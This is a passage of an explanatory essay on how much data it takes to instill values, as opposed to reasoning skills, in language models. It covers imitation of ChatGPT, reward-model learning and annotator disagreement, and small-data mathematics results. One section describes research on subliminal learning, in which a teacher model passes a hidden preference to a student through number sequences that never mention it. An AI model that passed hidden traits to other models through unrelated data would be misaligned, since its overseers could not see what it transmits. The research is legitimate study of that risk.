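The drop after training on conversations doesn't necessarily mean the students lost knowledge, since the test calls for answers of a few words and conversations teach a model to answer at length. The gain from the targeted questions fits the view that a narrow skill also takes little data to instill. For the larger model, those questions closed 7 of the 11 points between the base model and ChatGPT, which scored 31.

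The students did copy ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, base LLaMA also used one 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers with an authoritative tone, correct or not, rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues think this is why the crowd workers were so impressed, since noticing an error in a confident answer takes expertise or time.

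The student models became less harmful as they learned ChatGPT's manner. They wrote less toxic text than their base models in response to prompts that tend to provoke it, and they learned to decline questionable requests much as ChatGPT does. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a group with an equally good base model can copy another model's persona "without needing to annotate expensive finetuning data".

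This supports part of the argument that values are easy to instill, because some harmless behavior carried over even though knowledge didn't. But OpenAI had deliberately trained ChatGPT to refuse, and each refusal that a student copied reflected a decision about what to refuse. A developer without a teacher model would have to make those decisions again. The transfer was also incomplete. Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca produced toxic answers and stereotypes, and they took down its public demonstration partly because their content filters were inadequate. A toxicity score also doesn't show whether a value guides the behavior of either the student or the teacher.

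### Traits that no example mentions

Anyone who read ChatGPT's conversations could see the polite refusals in them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher can also pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on several open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

The researchers tell the teacher, in its system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation), that it loves wolves. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a student on 10,000 of these continuations, without the instruction about wolves, and ask it for its favorite animal. When the student was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, 8.9% of its answers mentioned wolves before training, and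 50.4% did afterwards in one setup.

Owain Evans, whose team carried out the original work, told Qureshi (2026) in an interview that changing which animals a model prefers also slightly changes the numbers it produces, in a way specific to that model. A student that learns to produce the same numbers therefore partly re-creates the preference. This explanation fits his team's finding that the effect is strongest when student and teacher share a base model. Nief and colleagues cite related work by Schrodi and others, who found that the trait passes to the student through the tokens on which teacher and student would have made different predictions. The effect disappeared when they left those tokens out of training.

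The conditions are narrow. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common kind of adapter that replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A,

where B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the change and r, the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. At much lower or higher ranks the effect weakened, and when the researchers trained all the weights it vanished. It also depended on the system prompt. The student that chose wolves in 50.4% of its answers had the same default prompt in training and testing, and without that prompt in the test the figure was 12.9%. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect at all.

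Nief and colleagues therefore consider subliminal learning a fragile by-product of one training method. They may be right about open models, but Cloud and colleagues also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't disclose. Evans reports similar effects in very small networks that aren't language models.

Even a fragile effect shows that counting relevant examples can be a misleading way to measure how much data it takes to instill a preference. None of the 10,000 number sequences is about wolves, so the count would be zero. Measuring the data in bits, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues do, is less misleading, because the tokens on which the teacher differs from the student add to the total. But you still couldn't tell from the total which trait those tokens carry.

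The risk is greatest when a company trains a small model on the output of its own larger model and the two share a base model. Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003, had different base models, so Alpaca probably learned little from it that a reader couldn't have found in the 52,000 answers.

### Datasets written by people

Small datasets written by people can also work, which is evidence that a teacher model doesn't explain all of the success of small-data fine-tuning. LIMA is the best-known example. People wrote nearly all of its answers, and the pretraining text of its base model, LLaMA, can't have included many ChatGPT conversations, because Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared.

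The PALMS experiment is older and more directly about values. Solaiman and Dennison published it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on their 80 human-written answers still changed the attitudes it expressed. So a model can come to show values without being trained on a chatbot's answers.

No Robots is a larger dataset of this kind. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* describes 10,000 instructions and answers by "skilled human annotators", 9,500 of them for training, modeled on the demonstrations for InstructGPT. The fields for who the annotators were and how they worked are blank. Those details have become important because some people paid to write text now use chatbots to do it. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) cites a finding that workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had started using language models for data they were supposed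 to produce by hand.

Tests can also make human-written data look worse than it is. Hugging Face warns that GPT-4 tends to give higher scores to models distilled from GPT models, so a model trained on the human-written No Robots dataset may score lower than its answers deserve. The same bias probably helped Zephyr, since GPT-4 both ranked its training answers and graded its test.

A chain of teachers also has to start somewhere. GPT-4 taught Zephyr, but *Dolma* (2024), summarizing OpenAI's disclosures, notes that GPT-4's own pretraining text came mainly from before September 2021, over a year before ChatGPT's release. InstructGPT had no earlier assistant of its kind to imitate, and its developers needed human answers and rankings for tens of thousands of prompts. So if a small dataset owes its success to a teacher with a history like InstructGPT's, counting the teacher's human data makes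 the total tens of times larger than LIMA's thousand examples, but still tiny compared with a pretraining corpus.

### Chatbot transcripts in pretraining text

A model fine-tuned only on human-written examples may still have learned from a teacher model, because its base model may have been trained on the teacher's outputs. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues collected about 90,000 ChatGPT dialogues from a single sharing site and observed that such dialogues were already widespread on the web. Any developer who has crawled the web since then will have picked some up, and many also deliberately add instructions and answers to their pretraining data, as Hewitt and colleagues noted.

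Even a tiny proportion could matter. Suppose one token in a million comes from chatbot conversations, in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. That makes

15 trillion / 1 million = 15 million tokens,

or 20 times as much text as LIMA's whole dataset. A base model trained on this corpus would have seen thousands of polite answers and refusals, along with a great many articles about what chatbots are like. A thousand human-written examples could then bring out an imitation of ChatGPT that pretraining had already put there.

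Outsiders can't easily find out the real proportion of transcripts in pretraining data. According to *Dolma*'s summary, OpenAI gave a rough date for GPT-4's corpus and said that most of the text is in English, but didn't break it down by kind. A token count also wouldn't settle how much influence the transcripts have, because a transcript in pretraining gets no special weight, while a developer may train on LIMA's examples for 15 passes.

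The objection is strongest for recent models, including the SmolLM3 and Olmo3 base models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested. It can't explain the results of PALMS and can explain little of LIMA's.

### What Alpaca cost

Alpaca's developers gave its price as under $600. The account below adds what that price left out, using LMSYS's figures for the student model's pretraining.

| Item | What it took | Included in the $600? |
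|---|---|---|
| Human examples | 175 instructions with answers | No |
| Curation | Researchers' time to design and test the data pipeline | No |
| Teacher's answers | 52,000, for under $500 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 24 GPU-hours, for under $100 | Yes |
| Teacher's post-training | Not public; InstructGPT used human answers to 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000 | No |
| Teacher's pretraining | Not public | No |
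| Student's pretraining | 82,000 GPU-hours on 1 trillion tokens | No |

Taori and colleagues paid at most about $4 per GPU-hour for fine-tuning. At that price, pretraining LLaMA would cost about $340,000, more than 500 times the $600 cost of Alpaca. But a developer needs the base model whatever they use it for, so pretraining isn't part of the marginal cost of good behavior.

The teacher's contribution is easier to price by asking what people would have charged for the same work. In a LessWrong thread on *Alpaca*, one commenter wrote that human labor would have made such datasets prohibitively expensive. Suppose that writing an answer takes half an hour, at the $15 an hour or so that Gudibande and colleagues paid their raters. Then

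52,000 × 0.5 × $15 = $390,000,

against the $500 that text-davinci-003 cost. For a thousand answers, the same sum gives $7,500. The teacher thus made a large difference to Alpaca's budget, but a developer who needs only a thousand examples can afford to do without one. Skilled writers would charge more, and somebody would have to check their work, though even at ten times the price a thousand answers would cost much less than pretraining LLaMA did.

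Whether to count the cost of the teacher's post-training depends on what the estimate is for. OpenAI paid that cost once, and any number of student models can copy the result, so the share that falls on the next chatbot of the same kind is close to zero. A developer training a system for decisions that no existing assistant handles well has no teacher model to copy. That developer would have to pay for the judgments in full, and they may be harder to make than those of OpenAI's labelers.

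### Separating the teacher from the data

A clean test would fine-tune a base model on answers written by people, using a model that had never seen a chatbot's answers. Researchers have come close with language models trained only on old books and newspapers. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, pretrained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They then built their own thousand-example version of LIMA. Each answer draws on a historical passage and may use only words from that passage, plus common function words such as "the". For a variant with longer conversations, they added 30 dialogues from sources such as catechisms, Dickens and parliamentary debates.

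Luo and colleagues report that their tuned models are comparable with other historical models whose developers relied more on modern language models for tuning. This suggests that a base model can learn to answer from a small dataset without chatbot transcripts. But the tuning still used teacher models, since Claude wrote the instructions and a language model helped choose which examples to keep. The base model is also weak. It scores 43.3% on an easy multiple-choice science test, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scores 77.4%. If it behaved badly, it would be unclear whether the cause was the lack of a teacher or the model's limited ability.

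*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on no text from after 1930. According to the project's code page, *talkie*, its tuning examples came from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, encyclopedias and poetry collections, which are far removed from chatbot output. However, the developers then used reinforcement learning, and Luo and colleagues cite talkie in arguing that feedback from modern AIs reintroduces modern behavior.

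A better experiment would use modern text that stops just before ChatGPT. Developers could pretrain two models of the same size, one on web text up to October 2022 and the other on the same text with chatbot transcripts mixed in. They would fine-tune copies of each on growing numbers of answers to the same prompts, written either by closely supervised people or by a current assistant, and matched for length. Let N be the number of examples a model needs to reach a chosen score on a test of values that includes temptations. Then

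saving due to the teacher = N(human answers, old text) / N(teacher's answers, old text),

saving due to transcripts = N(human answers, old text) / N(human answers, text with transcripts).

If both ratios were close to 1, the success of the small datasets would depend little on earlier assistants. If the model without transcripts needed 20,000 human answers where the others needed 1,000, earlier assistants' output would account for most of the apparent savings in data. People should do the grading because GPT-4 tends to give higher ratings to models trained on the output of related models. Pretraining two models of LLaMA's smaller size would take about 164,000 GPU-hours, or up to $700,000 at the rate Taori and colleagues paid.

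## How much preference data is needed

A developer with no teacher model to copy has to collect judgments from people. The most direct way to find out how many are enough is to test reward models, because they only score answers. Researchers can train one on 10,000 comparisons and another on 100,000, then see how much better the second predicts people's choices. This measures how much data a model needs to predict people's preferences, but not how much it needs to produce answers people prefer.

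### How a reward model learns from pairs

Most reward models, like InstructGPT's, predict a labeler's choice from the difference between two scores, σ(r(A) − r(B)). The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed this formula, now known as the Bradley-Terry model, in 1952 to score contestants from the results of paired contests. In a reward model, the contestants are answers. For each labeled pair, training reduces the loss

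loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)),

where w is the answer the labeler preferred and l is the other one. Suppose a new reward model gives both accounts of the moon landing a score of 0, and a labeler prefers the one about the special rocket. The model had put the chance of that choice at 50%, so the loss is 0.69. Training then raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's. The size of the step is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.5 here. Once the preferred answer leads by two points, that probability is only 0.12, and another label in its favor changes little. A label for an answer that trails by two points has a loss of 2.13 and a step of 0.88, so the model learns most from labels it didn't expect.

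When labelers disagree about a pair, their labels push the scores in opposite directions. If 73 out of 100 prefer A, the pushes balance when A's score is higher than the other's by log(73/27), or about one point.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that reward models apply the Bradley-Terry formula with far fewer comparisons per item than a league table does. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, ranked 130 models from 1.7 million votes, so each model was compared over 26,000 times on average. An answer in a preference dataset is usually compared only once. That is too little data to score each answer separately, so the reward model has to infer the score from features of the answer, which it gets from the language model it is built on.

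Sun and colleagues prove that the error of such a model shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows. Leaving out logarithms, their bound falls in proportion to

n^(−s/(s + d)),

where s measures how smoothly the true reward varies and d is the number of features. With s = 2 and four features, halving the bound takes 8 times as much data. With 4,096 features it takes 2^2049 times as much, which is more than anyone could ever collect. Since reward models do learn from a few thousand comparisons, most of what they learn presumably depends on a small number of features that pretraining has already supplied.

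The formula also assumes that every answer has one true value, and that annotators differ only because each perceives that value with some random bias. But people might also disagree because they want different things.

### What more comparisons add

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on increasingly large portions of four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons each. It tested the models on unseen pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a general benchmark for chat, reasoning and safety.

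On unseen pairs from the same dataset, the gains were largest for SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, at 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling of the data. The 7B models gained less per doubling than the smaller ones. On RewardBench, adding data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. The choice of dataset mattered more than the amount of data. SafeRLHF gave the best safety results at every size, and 10,000 of its examples worked better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

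Shen and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate by Stiennon and others, who trained reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points of accuracy, up to 65,000 comparisons. At that rate, going from 1,000 comparisons to 64,000 adds 6.6 points, and another 6.6 points would take about 4 million comparisons. Meta reported that the reward models for Llama 2 were still improving at 2.9 million comparisons. Accuracy can evidently keep rising as data is added, but each point takes nearly twice as many additional comparisons as the one before.

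Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, found an earlier plateau. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on different shares of HH-RLHF and measured how often it predicted the human label. Its average accuracy was 60.4% with 10% of the data, 64.8% with 30%, 65.6% with 40% and 64.9% with 50%. For helpfulness or harmlessness alone, 40% is only about 14,000 comparisons.

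This is weak evidence for a general limit, because the model was tiny and the researchers stopped at half the data. A larger model might have kept learning longer. When Afzali and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, average accuracy rose from 62.5% at 0.5 billion parameters to 65.7% at 7 billion, a small gain for a model 14 times the size.

### Millions of pairs and small curated sets

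In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided the cost of annotation by using votes on Stack Exchange. They made 15 million comparisons by pairing answers to the same question that had received different numbers of votes, and trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

More data steadily improved the models' ability to spot answers that contained planted errors or didn't address the question. On subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, only the 72B model kept improving as data was added. More data didn't make models of any size better at predicting subjective preferences, whether those of Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4.

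Wang and colleagues trace part of this to style. Very early in training, the model correctly judged 82% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed roughly level, while the second rose slowly for the rest of training. The quick early progress therefore came largely from favoring longer answers. The 72B model did better than the 7B model on subjective tests once they corrected for style, but even then neither improved with more data.

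They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on three existing preference datasets of very different sizes. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting reward models, without the Stack Exchange training.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Chatbot Arena votes | Mathematics | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 63.3% | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 63.2% | 72.1% | 69.7% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 66.2% | 76.6% | 62.9% |

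Guessing would get 50% of the votes right. Training on 7,000 comparisons added 13 points to that, and training on over a hundred times as many added only 3 more. Scores on mathematics rose by twice as much, while scores on harmlessness fell. The decline shows that a large general collection can teach a model less about harm than a small one, but it doesn't show that extra data is harmful in itself, because the datasets differ in content as well as size.

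HelpSteer2 is a small, carefully prepared dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that three to five annotators rated each answer for helpfulness, and that the published version leaves out the pairs on which they disagreed most. A 70B reward model that NVIDIA trained with this data predicted 64.2% of Chatbot Arena votes, and no other open model that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared with its own predicted more.

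Liu and colleagues then far exceeded that figure using much more data. They collected 40 million public comparisons and kept 26 million. People checked a small share, language models labeled others using similar human-checked pairs as a guide, and reward models filtered the rest. An 8B model trained on the result predicted 77.3% of the votes. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised its accuracy to 79.8%.

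The amount of data doesn't explain these results by itself. In an earlier version of the experiment, 12 million unfiltered pairs gave no improvement over the small starting set, while filtered pairs kept helping. About 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8B model to beat the best earlier 70B model on average. The base model also mattered, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 77.3% and Qwen3-8B only 70.6% with the same 26 million pairs. Because the pairs came from over 40 public collections, some may have resembled the test more closely than earlier training data did.

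In all of these studies, simply adding more comparisons did little for subjective preferences. The Stack Exchange results suggest that a plateau in the mid-60s might be a limit, but Liu and colleagues found that it wasn't for Chatbot Arena votes, at least with better labels.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

A reward model can't match every label if the labelers don't match one another. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Suppose that each pair has an underlying right answer, that each annotator finds it with probability q, and that annotators err independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

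a = q² + (1 − q)².

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

With a = 0.73, the square root is about 0.68 and q is about 0.84. A perfect reward model would therefore match a single annotator only 84% of the time. An imperfect one that picks the underlying answer with probability m would match the annotator with probability

mq + (1 − m)(1 − q).

If a model matches 66% of labels, m is about 74%. So a score in the mid-60s is better than it looks, but still well below the ceiling unless the annotators agree less than 73% of the time.

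Independent labeling errors lower test scores more than they hinder learning. Shen and colleagues randomly reversed 30% of their training labels, and the reward models still reached 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. If 84% of the labels were originally right, 64% are right after the reversals, so on average the labels still favor the right answer. The models mainly became less confident, with predicted probabilities closer to 50%.

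The 84% figure also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and people are evenly split on the other 54%. Agreement is still 73% (46% plus half of the other 54%), but no model can match more than 73% of labels. The ceiling lies between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

The summarization data allow a rough check. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports that agreement in these data was 72%, and that taking the majority vote of three annotators raised it to 77%. The majority vote should have raised agreement to 78% if all pairs were equally hard, and left it at 72% if people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The reported 77% is close to the figure expected if all pairs were equally hard.

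But this check can't distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. If 84% of people really prefer A and 16% really prefer B, two people chosen at random will also agree 73% of the time, and the best model will also match 84% of labels. If the other 16% of labels are random mistakes, the model is right to differ from them, and asking three people about each pair would make 93% of the majority labels right. If they are real preferences, the model reflects only the majority's, and an assistant trained with it may fail the same minority of users every time. *CAPE* (2025), a paper that argues for a rival training method, takes the second view, holding that two annotators who disagree are often both right by their own values and that asking more people only measures the disagreement more precisely.

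The assumption that annotators err independently is also strong. If most of them prefer confident answers, they will make the same mistakes, and a model that shares their bias will score higher than one that judges correctly.

### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement between annotators in two datasets with several annotators per pair. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, even excluding cases where annotators had only slight preferences. The researchers then read 100 divisive pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely reasons, often more than one per pair.

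Annotators disagreed most often about length, which played a part in 38% of the divisive pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. In one case, they disagreed over whether 356 words of advice or 53 was better for someone choosing between a gold and a silver necklace. In about a fifth of cases the request was ambiguous. Other disagreements were about formatting or taste in poems. Factual errors and similar faults played a part in 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than careless work.

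Only a minority of these disputes were about values. In MultiPref, 16% involved safety, such as whether to list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and 20% were about which of two refusals was better. Much of the ceiling therefore comes from disagreement over manner, and a reward model could stop improving at that ceiling without having learned anything about harder moral questions.

Other evidence suggests that mistakes also matter. Gooding and Mansoor report that researchers in the summarization project agreed 65% to 80% of the time when labeling the same pairs, and about 95% after discussing them. Some may have given in to their colleagues, but they could also check the summaries against the original post. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check training labels under different conditions. Their corrections raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points when they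 had only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines, a search engine and other tools. The larger gain suggests that some disagreement came from mistakes rather than taste.

Standard reward models handle real disagreement among annotators poorly. When people split evenly between two answers, the model should give both nearly equal scores, but Zhang and colleagues found that standard Bradley-Terry models favored one answer about as strongly as when annotators agreed. They also tested whether a small gap between scores could identify the divisive pairs, using a measure on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. The Bradley-Terry models got 0.44 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on every annotator's label rather than only the majority's.

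The researchers then built a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer, so it can represent an answer that some people love and others dislike. On the same measure, it scored 0.62 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. It predicted labels as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models, at 66% and 68%. So the annotations contained some information about disagreement that the usual method had missed and that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

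Pairs that annotators disagree on can still be useful for training, in moderation. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 pairs of summaries each. The four sets were the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced range, and a random sample. The balanced set gave the most accurate model and the low-agreement set the least accurate.

This makes sense in terms of information. A single label tells the model which of two answers is better with

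1 − H(p) bits,

where p is the share of people who choose the better answer and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). That is 1 bit if everyone agrees, 0.37 bits at 84% and nothing at an even split. One pair of summaries in the dataset had split 22 annotators 11 to 11, so a single vote on it would have been a coin toss. But unanimous pairs often differ so obviously that a model learns little it couldn't have guessed.

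The choice of training set also affected which qualities the models judged well. On other summaries rated by experts, the high-agreement model's scores correlated best with ratings of factual consistency (0.75, against 0.35 for the balanced model). The balanced model's scores correlated better with ratings of relevance (0.74 against 0.51) and coherence. Discarding disputed pairs can therefore change which qualities a reward model rewards, although this experiment, with 2,000 summaries per set, doesn't establish that the same is true of moral judgments.

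### What a plateau means

If a reward model stops improving after 10,000 comparisons, it may have learned what people value, which would support the view that instilling values takes little data. It may instead have reached the limit of what can be learned from pairwise labels.

One such limit is that a preference pair records which answer is better, not whether either is good. If a labeler picks the less flattering of two flattering answers, the pair doesn't show that both were bad. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute measure of value. Pairs also leave out the labeler's reasons. If a labeler prefers a short, true answer about the Great Wall to a long, false one, that pair doesn't show whether truth or brevity decided the choice.

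A single score per answer also can't represent some combinations of values. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, and adding more votes in the same proportions doesn't change that.

To separate these explanations, researchers could ask many people to label the same test pairs and calculate the ceiling directly. If a model levels off at 66% and the ceiling is 80%, something other than disagreement among annotators stopped it. Researchers could also tell the model which annotator gave each label. If the model then predicted new pairs better, that would mean annotators differ in consistent ways, which random mistakes wouldn't produce.

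Another option is to remove human disagreement by taking labels from a fixed model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a 70B reward model to label the data and trains smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If a learning curve for model labels flattened at the same point as one for human labels, disagreement among people couldn't be the main cause of the flattening.

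Researchers could test whether pairwise labels are limiting performance by adding written reasons or criteria to the same pairs. If performance then levelled off at a higher point than with ordinary labels, that would show the labels had left out useful information. In *CDRRM* (2026), a judge that works from written criteria improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 examples, then hardly at all up to 20,000. Its developers think the criteria made the task simpler.

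The most informative test for values would use pairs of answers in which the value favors one and an easier substitute favors the other, such as a short, true answer and a long, false one. The Stack Exchange experiment comes close to such a test. Its models were still learning to spot planted errors long after their scores on ordinary preferences had leveled off.

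## Whether values are cheaper than reasoning skills

The argument that values take little data to instill includes the claim that capabilities take far more, so measuring how much data values need tests only half of it. The claim about capabilities seemed safe in 2023, when developers taught models to reason with tens or hundreds of thousands of worked solutions. But in 2025 several groups improved models' mathematics with datasets no larger than LIMA's, and one group did it with a single problem.

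### Competition mathematics from a thousand examples

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly helps. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open assistant with 32 billion parameters, on 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They started from tens of millions of problems and discarded any that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. From the rest, they kept only those that stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, usually got wrong.

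The solutions came from official answers, human experts and several models, again including R1. The researchers removed solutions with wrong answers, then selected those with longer explanations of the difficult steps and frequent checks of the results.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned the same assistant on 1,000 examples. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, including Stanford's PhD qualifying exam in probability, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They removed badly formatted questions and then any that the 7B or 32B version of Qwen2.5 could answer, which left 24,496. They drew most of the final 1,000 from these, spread them over 50 fields, and favored questions on which Gemini had reasoned at length. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

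The table gives scores on the 2024 AIME and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems of varying difficulty.

| Data used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, tested by Ye and colleagues | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| OpenThoughts, with solutions by R1 | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| Random part of NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |
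| None, tested by Muennighoff and colleagues | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| All of s1's candidate questions | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |

The two groups' starting scores for the same model differ by ten points on AIME, which has only 30 problems. Training on 1,000 of the s1 questions and training on all 59,000 gave scores that differ by one problem, or 3.3 points. Muennighoff and colleagues calculate that the larger set could be anything from 13 points worse to 20 points better. But the gains from the small sets are too big to be explained by this much variation, and LIMO's extend well beyond its training data. That data contained no Chinese, yet the model's score on a 2024 Chinese high school contest rose from 27.3% to 75.4%.

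Neither dataset can have taught the model much mathematics. When Muennighoff and colleagues had Claude grade the solutions in their thousand examples, it judged only 53.6% correct. They had kept the wrong ones because they wanted to demonstrate a way of reasoning. They could also improve the trained model without further training, by using a program that blocked the model from ending its reasoning and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after "Wait" was added and found three. This method raised the model's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%.

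Both groups explain their results much as Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's. They think the model could already reason after pretraining, and that the examples only prompted it to use that ability.

### A single problem, and 78 projects

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used no written solutions. They took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialized in mathematics, and had it attempt one problem over and over, with a program rewarding each correct answer. The problem is about wind on a sail, where pressure P depends on area A and wind speed V:

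P = k × A × V³.

The pressure is 4 pounds on 2 square feet at 8 miles per hour, so k is 1/256. We need the speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds, so V³ = 2,048 and V is about 12.7. The answer key's 12.8 is slightly wrong.

Training on the sail problem raised the model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on a single geometry problem raised it to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems that included both. But the model had almost nothing to learn from the sail problem, since it already answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts before training.

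"One example" also leaves out most of the work. Each training step used 1,024 attempts at the problem, and the MATH500 score peaked at step 1,860, after

1,860 × 1,024 ≈ 1.9 million attempts.

By then the model's solutions to the sail problem had become multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, but its answers to test problems were still readable. The researchers had also needed a training run on all 1,209 problems to choose this one, though nearly every other problem they tried also gave a large gain.

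Most of the gain came from format. The test program counts only answers that the model puts in a marked box, and the base model boxed its answer for just 60% of the MATH500 problems. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any attempt with a readable answer, right or wrong, the score rose to 65.4%. That accounts for 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained, or 80%. When they instead marked 929,725, a number the model practically never gave, as the correct answer, the score still reached 64.4%. This is probably because their method also encourages varied output, which alone raised the score to 63.4% within 20 steps. The remaining seven points or so may come from better reasoning, as the researchers believe.

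*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Its 78 examples are complete records of people and a model working together on programming or research, including the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the user's feedback. Sixty of the tasks came from the real work of developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from code changes on GitHub. In one task, the user asks for a browser version of the board game gomoku, then for undo and replay buttons, and finally for computer opponents of increasing strength.

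The resulting model scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a benchmark from the same group, compared with 45.1% for GLM-4.5 and less for three other large open models. The researchers also report a 53.7% improvement over training on 10,000 examples, which would put that model at about 48% if the improvement is relative. But their examples average 42,400 tokens, so the dataset contains

78 × 42,400 ≈ 3.3 million tokens,

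over four times as much text as LIMA's. By number of examples, it looks 13 times smaller.

### The same argument applied to mathematics

If LIMA shows that a model needs little fine-tuning data to learn values, LIMO shows by the same reasoning that it needs little to learn competition mathematics. People can object that the model had already learned most of the mathematics in pretraining, but that objection applies just as well to values.

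Two differences between the experiments could support the view that values are easier to instill than reasoning skills. First, Zhou and colleagues began with a base model, whereas the LIMO and s1 experiments began with a finished assistant. Second, people wrote nearly all of LIMA's answers, while Gemini wrote all of s1's solutions and R1, which had itself learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, wrote some of LIMO's. In a comparison on 500 problems, Ye and colleagues found that training on the best-explained solutions gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst. If few people can write such solutions in quantity, then teaching reasoning required a teacher model that took many resources to build, while teaching good manners didn't.

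This is a fair point, and the sail problem answers only part of it. Wang and colleagues started from a base model and used no teacher's solutions, but their base model was built for mathematics. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general assistant, training on the same problem raised the MATH500 score only from 40.8% to 45.8%. Training on all 1,209 problems did no better, so the small gain was not due to having too few problems.

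### Style improves faster than accuracy

Raghavendra and colleagues have the best evidence that skills need more data than manners. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. In each case, the score P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b depends on the model and the task. With b = 5, for instance, ten times as much data multiplies the score by 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. This can't continue forever, because a score can't pass 100%, but it shows no sudden leveling off after the first thousand examples.

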